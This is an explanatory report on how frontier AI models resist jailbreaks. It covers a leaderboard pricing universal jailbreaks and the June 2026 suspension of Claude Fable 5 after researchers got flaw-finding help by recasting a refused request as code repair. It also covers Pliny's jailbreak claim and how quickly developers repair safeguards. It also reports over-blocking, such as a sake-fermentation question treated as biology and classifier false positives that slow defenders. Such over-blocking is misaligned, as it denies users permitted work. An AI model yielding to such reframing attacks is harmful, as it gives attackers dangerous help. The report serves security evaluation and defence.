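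The models rarely answered these questions without a jailbreak. When Timm and colleagues asked each of the 360 questions ten times without one, Grok answered 15 at least once, Gemini and Sol answered one each, and Fable answered none.

### Two models broke and two held

In the table, an attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it passed in at least one of the five domains. The last row gives a separate estimate for an attacker who needs just one jailbreak for a particular domain.

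| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-picked attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spent per jailbreak found at random | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of one jailbreak for a chosen domain, except biology | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

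Attacks hand-picked by a skilled tester were far more likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks. The share rose from about 6% to 77% for Grok and from about 2% to 46% for Gemini. A skilled tester with this toolkit would rarely need more than a few attempts against either model. The hand-picked attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the tester's skill seems to have made attacks on existing weak points more effective without uncovering new ones.

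FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the results of the two searches and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Each is a distinct combination of techniques, but many use the same techniques, so SpaceXAI has fewer than 448 separate flaws to repair.

The difference between the companies goes back at least one generation. FAR.AI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreak for either. Ten hand-picked attacks for biology had worked on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains. In August 2026, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, found a clearer decline between the two versions, with Grok falling from 70.28 to 45.20 on its own security index, while Fable 5 scored 98.01.

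FAR.AI didn't report how often the models blocked harmless requests, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much the stronger safeguards inconvenience users. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and switched him to an older model. But strong safeguards don't have to block many harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood all 1,500 attacks, and it refused only about 1% of harmless requests in SecureBio's biology tests.

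### Why biology was different

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is therefore wrong to say that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The $58 is the average cost of an attack that passes in at least one domain.

Some of the models' apparent strength in biology could come from grading errors. FAR.AI's automated graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks in a sample of biology answers. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology question would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as a universal jailbreak. However, the graders also missed 27% of real jailbreaks for explosives, which would lower a perfect attack's score to 73%, and Grok and Gemini still had universal jailbreaks there. The graders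 must therefore miss fewer answers from the best attacks, so grading errors probably don't explain the whole biology result.

The companies' filters are better evidence that biology really was harder. When Timm and colleagues asked the biology questions plainly, Google's system blocked at least 97% of them before Gemini began to answer, and SpaceXAI's blocked at least 80%. In the other domains, Google's system blocked less than 3% of the questions and SpaceXAI's less than 40%.

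Gleave says developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to become ready for general use. He thinks chemistry is also harder to protect. International conventions already name the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive information is how to make them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industrial chemistry.

### How FAR.AI calculates a price

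The average price is the amount FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok at $58 each, which implies total spending of about $3,650, and 18 for Gemini at $278 each, which implies about $5,000. Gemini's average price is nearly five times Grok's mainly because FAR.AI found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok, but also because it spent 37% more on Gemini, perhaps due to higher usage charges or longer answers.

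An average cost can make a single jailbreak look cheaper than it is. FAR.AI's average for cyberattacks on Grok was only $24, but many of the successful attacks were close variations on each other. If ten working attacks all depend on one idea, an attacker has to find that idea, but if the ten are unrelated, finding any one of them is enough.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs one jailbreak in a chosen domain. This attacker tries each attack on eight questions and tests the promising ones on about 100. After a correction for near-duplicates, the cost of a jailbreak for cyberattacks rises from $24 to $206 on Grok and is $581 on Gemini. If the attacker skips the quick check and tests every attack in full, the cost rises to $954 on Grok and about $6,200 on Gemini. Grok remains cheaper to break than Gemini under every method the researchers tried.

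### Where the $14,000 comes from

When FAR.AI finds no successful attacks on a model, it can't calculate a price per success, so it estimates a minimum price using a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If 0.3% of the attacks in the pool worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% work.

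At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have to test about 333 attacks on average. FAR.AI multiplies that number by the estimated cost of testing each attack and gets $14,200, which implies about $43 per attack. The $14,200 is a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try.

FAR.AI gives the same figure, $14,200, for every combination of model and domain in which it found nothing, including biology on Grok. The figure therefore can't show whether Fable or Sol is harder to jailbreak, or whether either has stronger biology defences than Grok.

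FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares Grok's average price of $58 with a minimum for Fable and Sol that was calculated by a different method. With the same method for both, the minimum is 69 to 139 times Grok's price, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. For an attacker who tests everything in full, it is only 2.3 times Gemini's price for cyberattacks. The real gaps could be much larger, because nobody knows how far the true cost of breaking Fable and Sol exceeds $14,200.

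The calculation estimates the cost only of attacks drawn at random from FAR.AI's pool. But government testers found universal jailbreaks for Sol's cyber safeguards using their own methods, and Gleave himself thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks.

### What automation does to human hours

Automated search has also defeated classifier-guarded systems, which makes human hours a less stable measure of how hard a model is to break. Once FAR.AI had built its toolkit, even its simple random search needed no human guidance, so each additional jailbreak of Grok took almost no human time.

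A hypothetical expert needs 40 hours to jailbreak a model by hand, but could instead spend two hours setting up a search that runs overnight and costs $3,000. Counting only the expert's hours, the search makes the defence look 20 times weaker, although the developer hasn't changed it. If testers start using automation in the same year that a developer doubles the strength of its safeguards, the hours may still fall and hide the improvement.

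An attack's cost in money includes the computing but not the work that went into the tools. To make results comparable over time, testers would need to report the hours they worked, the computing cost and the tools they started with.

### Do other tests give the same ranking?

The security team at Cisco, a networking company, tested 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to refusals. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the adaptive attacks succeeded 88% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning turned off, 73% on Gemini 3 Pro, nearly 25% on GPT-5.4 and 11% to 16% on Claude models. These are older models, but the companies rank in much the same order as on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

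Cisco's rankings still depended on the kind of attack. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but had the lowest failure rate in adaptive conversations, at about 8%. Turning on Grok's reasoning cut its failure rate roughly in half. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings, so both may be easier to break at lower settings than the leaderboard suggests.

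FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but searches found no later edition. On 11 November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still described only the four models from July, so no comparable price is available for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. FAR.AI's current test couldn't confirm OpenAI's claim that Astra is more robust than Sol, because Sol already has the best possible result. FAR.AI would need harder attacks to measure a difference between them.

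Gray Swan's newer *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which Gray Swan added in November 2026. If every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 44% on Neon and 13% on Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A gap between Google and OpenAI seems to have remained, but these figures can't show whether it had narrowed since July, because Gray Swan counts single successes and FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks.

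### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered attack from the pool should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The standard is deliberately low, so a model that meets it may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Failing it means that a model can be broken with techniques that other companies already block.

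Timm and colleagues argue that every developer could meet the standard with defences that are already public and in use. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering inputs and outputs separately, and training the model to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. They also want developers to test techniques together as well as one at a time.

The results support this argument well. Anthropic and OpenAI both use several layers of defence, and both withstood all the attacks. Google and SpaceXAI had also made biology much harder to jailbreak than other domains, so they clearly know how to build stronger safeguards. Gleave says some of the difference comes from priorities. When FAR.AI reports what it considers a severe universal jailbreak, one developer may treat it as an emergency while another says fixing it isn't on its roadmap.

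It is less clear how easily the others could catch up. FAR.AI hasn't tested the recommended defences on Grok or Gemini, and it says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of work. Cybersecurity may be especially costly to protect, because dangerous requests look much like ordinary ones and, as Gleave points out, much of the revenue comes from coding. Fable and Sol show that a company can sell a coding model and still meet the standard, but not how many legitimate programmers a competitor would have to inconvenience to do the same.

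### Does the weakest model set the risk for everyone?

FAR.AI argues that if one model refuses an attacker, they will try another, so everyone's security depends heavily on the most weakly defended frontier model the attacker can access. This is true only if that model can do the dangerous task.

Suppose planning a particular attack requires a capability of 8 on a ten-point scale. A model that scores 6 is little help even if anyone can jailbreak it, so the risk depends on the safeguards of a rival that scores 9. Once the badly defended model improves to 8, the attacker can use it instead. The rival's stronger safeguards then do little to prevent that attack, though they still matter for tasks that require a 9.

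Grok 4.5 isn't far behind the best-defended models in general ability. F5 Labs gives it an average capability score of 53.8%, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. But a general average doesn't measure how well a model can help someone make a weapon, and FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers it obtained were accurate.

Studies differ on how much ability a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. According to Cognitive Revolution, researchers at ETH Zurich found that accuracy fell by as much as 92% in one experiment, while a later Anthropic study found almost no loss in newer frontier models. Gleave concludes that developers shouldn't count on a loss of ability for protection.

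The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a scale that rates a cyber jailbreak mainly by how much capability it adds to existing models and tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. If someone jailbreaks a model to knock a website offline, the capability score may be zero, because criminals already sell that service. By the same reasoning, a cheap jailbreak of Grok matters most where Grok can do something that easier targets can't. The group's founders benefit from a scale that gives many jailbreaks low scores, but the comparison with existing tools is sensible. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the group advises against relying on it before then.

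The weakest model also differs by domain. Grok and Gemini are much easier to jailbreak than Fable or Sol for help with chemical weapons, but FAR.AI's random search found no such difference for biology.

Open-weight models are the easiest to break. FAR.AI tests each leading one and has never needed more than a few hours to break it, but it left them out of the first version of its leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining risk of misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Better safeguards on Grok and Gemini would still help with any dangerous task that open-weight models can't yet do, but the benefit would shrink as open-weight models caught up.

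## What happened when a jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred the company from giving any foreign national access to it. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone and brought it back on 1 July. The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find flaws in software after it had refused to look for them. Pliny the Liberator separately announced a jailbreak of the same model that week. Neither method appears to have been a universal jailbreak. The dispute over Amazon's report was mostly about whether the help the researchers obtained was dangerous.

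### What the safeguards had to protect

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations for defensive work because of how well it can hack. In an Anthropic test built around the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit (code that turns a software flaw into an attack) in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, previously the most capable Claude model open to the public, did so in 8.8%.

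Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the same two-stage design as Anthropic's next-generation classifiers, in which a probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. When the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead of Fable 5. On one set of exploit-writing tasks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

A blocked user therefore still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 would give. The cyber classifiers withhold only the additional help Fable 5 could give, so an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that gets no more than Opus 4.8 would have provided.

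### What testers found before the release

Anthropic gave outside testers realistic hacking tasks, including writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that failure to complete one would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The testers included three private firms (Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE) and participants in two bounties run with Gray Swan. AISI used its own methods to test the safeguards.

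| Test | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 10 days on two approaches | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
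| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

CyberScoop says internal and external teams spent the 1,000 hours testing Fable 5, but the system card attributes the hours to the public bounty, whose participants were attacking Opus 4.8. The result is still relevant because Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data. The bounty on Fable 5 itself was far smaller.

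If every hour had the same chance of success, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would be decent evidence that finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average. That estimate applies only under the bounty's rules. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifier blocked them. A real attacker might be able to do both.

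Anthropic's automated attacker completed only 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, a result that is more impressive for the model's defences because the attacker could go back and try again. The same attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. However, Anthropic had used automated attacks to improve the classifiers, so Fable 5 may have been better prepared for this attacker than for an unfamiliar one.

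AISI made faster progress, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still working on this when Fable 5 came out. AISI cautions that these were interim results from a short test, and that its times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

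Anthropic had predicted that its safeguards would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but against single questions they held for only hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Whether that is true depends on what a universal jailbreak has to unlock. AISI's first technique might have passed a test of separate questions, like OpenAI's biology bounties, but Anthropic was mainly concerned with long tasks, which it considers necessary for widespread abuse.

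### Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Shortly afterwards, Pliny announced that he had "liberated" it using several AI agents. SecurityWeek covered the dispute that week. Pliny also posted what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its personality and refusals. Anthropic doesn't treat a leaked system prompt as a security problem and publishes such prompts itself.

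Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest wouldn't meaningfully help anyone cause real harm. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

Anthropic was in a much better position than outsiders to check, because it keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. But it was judging its own product, and a review can miss an attack that the company's monitoring doesn't recognise. Pliny's screenshots are also inconclusive, because they could show at most that Fable 5 kept answering after it should have refused, not that the classifiers had failed.

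### The Amazon report

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers shared their findings privately. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review the paper. Moussouris created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee at the US Commerce Department. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read it.

As she describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

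Moussouris says this did not bypass the model's safeguards, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. But Fable 5 had refused to look for flaws when the researchers asked openly, so getting round that refusal was a narrow jailbreak, even if Anthropic's block was overcautious.

An attacker could use the same process. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing repairs. Both could be describing the same output, since one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw.

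The two claims about Fable 5 had little in common:

| | Pliny's claim | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation | Finding flaws in software, with one demonstration of an exploit |
| Evidence | Screenshots on X | A paper shared privately |
| Anthropic's reply | Some outputs came from elsewhere; the rest was public information | The outputs were real, but weaker models could produce them |
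| Known consequence | None | Export controls and a new classifier |

Some coverage doesn't make clear which claim it is about. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that someone bypassed the restriction on creating cyberattacks "within days", without naming Pliny or Amazon. That wording is too strong for Amazon's method, because the researchers obtained repairs and one demonstration rather than an attack.

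### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before telling the White House. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

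Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic got. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an administration official who said that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company was given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, to take both models down because of an unspecified threat to national security. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable 5 as such a threat.

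At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

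Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the first round of talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The government's case

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the threat in detail, so the government's reasoning is known mostly from unnamed officials. They said the jailbreak gave access to dangerous parts of Mythos 5. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they weren't as capable as Mythos. At least five other companies had called officials about the model, but Axios doesn't say what they reported.

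Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with their thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have acted if Anthropic, instead of dismissing the problem as an isolated case, had fixed it or paused access. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the issue was serious but should be easy to resolve.

Officials had good reason to be concerned. They had learned that a safeguard on a model with exceptional hacking ability had failed within days, and they couldn't know how much more the same method would unlock. A short pause would have given them time to find out. It is harder to see why the order also had to cut off American allies and the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5.

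The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. According to that reporting, officials were unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic responded that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access with it (Fortune, 2026).

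The government and Anthropic were also in a legal fight over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the order reflected "objective national security concerns or something else". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick had relied on powers that weren't designed for AI systems people use over the internet. All this makes the order poor evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, though officials may still have been worried about it.

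### Could weaker models do the same?

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the flaws Fable 5 had found without any jailbreak. By the end of the month it had tested this more widely, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

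About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the paper when they signed, so the letter is weaker evidence about Amazon's method than Anthropic's tests are.

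Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but not what the method could have done with harder examples. Many models can find publicly known flaws, and the planted ones may have been easy too. The officials feared that somebody would use the method on important software and find flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find.

Anthropic could have tested that by applying the method to difficult code and comparing Fable 5's results with those of Opus 4.8 and unrestricted Mythos 5. If Fable 5 had done no better than Opus 4.8, the government's main concern would have been much weaker. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

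Anthropic also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, companies could release hardly any new models. Test results support this warning, because by December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, and narrow ones are easier to find. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

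### The safety margin

Anthropic calls the Amazon finding a borderline case because it involved a request inside Fable 5's safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A made-up example shows how the margin limits the damage from a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and an attacker's disguise lowers the score by 30 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 up, a request that deserves a 90 gets through with a score of 60. If it blocks everything from 40 up, that request stays blocked, and the disguise works only for requests that deserve between 40 and 69. The drawback is that the lower threshold also blocks honest users whose requests fall in that range.

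Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It prohibits help with activities such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits, because both security professionals and criminals do this work. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests and blocks others as a safety margin. The last group is benign work, such as debugging and repairing known flaws.

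Most of what Amazon obtained fits the two less dangerous groups, which supports Anthropic's description of it as routine defensive work. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A short demonstration for a known flaw is much less dangerous than a finished attack, but under Anthropic's own categories it may have gone beyond the safety margin.

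### The new classifier and its cost

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier to recognise Amazon's technique. The classifier now blocks it in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model might reveal information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

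Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. When it flags one, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour described in the paper without making the model worse for defenders. The new classifier blocks the technique, which partly contradicts her warning, but it also produces more false positives, which make the model worse for defenders as she predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that these false positives hurt organisations that will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use other models. We can't tell whether the fix was worthwhile without figures for how often the classifier interrupts legitimate work.

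Tom's Hardware reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards, whose failure had led to the order, and the new ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic doesn't give the tests' scores or say how many hours they took, and it had an obvious interest in reporting the praise.

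### The proposed severity scale

The dispute showed that companies and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

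Assessors score a jailbreak on the scale's four criteria (capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability) and add up the scores. They may raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, meaning that the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can do with the tools they already have, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

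The following scoring of Amazon's finding is only an illustration. Neither Anthropic nor the government is known to have published a score for it.

| Criterion | Evidence | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | The request was simple, but the researchers did several steps by hand | Medium |
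| Discoverability | The technique used ordinary wording, and the press had described it by 15 June | Maximum |

On this scoring, the finding is CJS-0, and the last three rows don't affect the rating. If the method had let Fable 5 find even a few flaws that other models couldn't, the capability gain would be above zero, the other scores would count, and the high discoverability score would raise the rating. The scale alone therefore wouldn't have settled the argument between Anthropic and the government, because they disagreed about the first criterion.

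The same jailbreak can also be rated differently at different times. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that does so today scores zero because ordinary scanners can detect the flaw.

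This is sensible for judging risk on a given day, but it means the ratings can't be used to track whether safeguards are getting stronger. If a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers' existing tools improve, and a jailbreak of Fable 5 could get a lower rating even though Anthropic's defences are no better.

### What has happened since

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. A brief search found no published results from this programme or from the private bounty, which Anthropic had continued by paying testers by the hour. Nor did the search find a later version of Anthropic's severity scale, which the company still labels an early draft. The Frontier Model Forum's separate draft also gives most weight to capability gain.

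Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks didn't produce one in July. AISI's latest published result is the interim one from before the release, when its testers were modifying their attack to work on long tasks. It is not publicly known whether they succeeded.

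## How fast are jailbreaks repaired, and do repairs stop new ones?

A jailbreak does less harm if the developer repairs the safeguards before anyone misuses it. The fastest documented repair took OpenAI one business day, but it fixed a security flaw in a product, not a jailbreak that got dangerous answers out of a model. Developers have published almost no repair times for that kind of jailbreak. Experiments suggest that a developer can use a few examples to block a whole family of similar attacks, but that these examples help much less against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

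### How a repair works

A repair starts when someone reports the jailbreak or the developer notices it in its own traffic. The developer then reproduces it, changes the safeguards and, ideally, asks the person who found it to try again.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such cycle. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI's testers probed prototypes of the biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. Some flaws let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI fixed these by changing the product's configuration. It fixed others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers further.

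Developers can update a classifier much more often than the model it guards. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so a model's own refusals are often months behind the latest attacks.

A quick repair helps only if the developer hears about the jailbreak early. If attackers use a jailbreak for 30 days before anyone reports it, and the repair takes one day, they still have 31 days to use it. Some attackers are unlikely to tell the developer what they find. For example, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in AI Frontiers, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

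### How long repairs have taken

The two most precise repair times are both for security flaws in ChatGPT agent. CAISI found a way to take over the computer the agent was using and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The security firm Aurascape reported a different flaw on 4 August 2025. OpenAI confirmed it that day and fixed it within two weeks.

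| Problem | Time to repair | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent, 2025 | One business day | OpenAI says it fixed the flaws |
| Aurascape's flaw in ChatGPT agent, August 2025 | Within two weeks | Aurascape says OpenAI fixed the flaw |
| AISI's biology jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards, May to August 2025 | Not stated | New universal jailbreaks became harder to find |
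| Government testers' jailbreaks of Claude's classifiers, by September 2025 | Not stated | Anthropic patched some flaws and redesigned its safeguards after one jailbreak |
| AISI's cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Not stated | AISI couldn't check the final version |
| AISI's cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Before the July launch | AISI expected further testing to find similar ones |
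| Amazon's technique for Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | About three weeks, mostly with the model offline | A new classifier blocked it more than 99% of the time |

The one-day repair is a poor guide to how long jailbreaks take to repair. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a particular piece of code, then check that the attack no longer works. A classifier update has no clear end point, because an attacker can reword the request and try again.

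Repairs made before launch are the safest because the public never gets to use the jailbreak. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT agent before its release, and that 16 of them exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Testers also found seven universal exploits. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI used the findings to deploy fixes before launch.

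By the end of the 2025 work on biology, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI says an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. If so, the repairs had made the system considerably safer, though it could still be jailbroken. But an attacker who spread the work over many accounts might have lasted longer. The description of AISI's view also comes from OpenAI.

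Developers can also fix the underlying weakness that an attack exploits. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded Claude's classifiers, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the weakness behind it. A redesign probably takes longer than a patch for a single attack, but it should stop more future attacks.

### Learning from a handful of examples

The idea of repairing a whole family of jailbreaks at once goes back at least to Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They had seen new defences broken within hours of publication, and proposed that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and adapt quickly instead of relying on a defence never to fail.

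They tested this on six published strategies for jailbreaking models. For each one, they gave a language model an example of a successful attack and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write similar attacks for other forbidden requests. This step, which they call proliferation, produced about 1,000 new examples per strategy. They combined these with harmless requests to retrain a classifier that checks users' prompts.

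They then measured how often attacks succeeded against three guarded models, including GPT-4o. After the classifier had learned from one real example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%. Peng and colleagues also altered each strategy in ways the classifier hadn't seen, to imitate an attacker adapting to the repair. The success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%.

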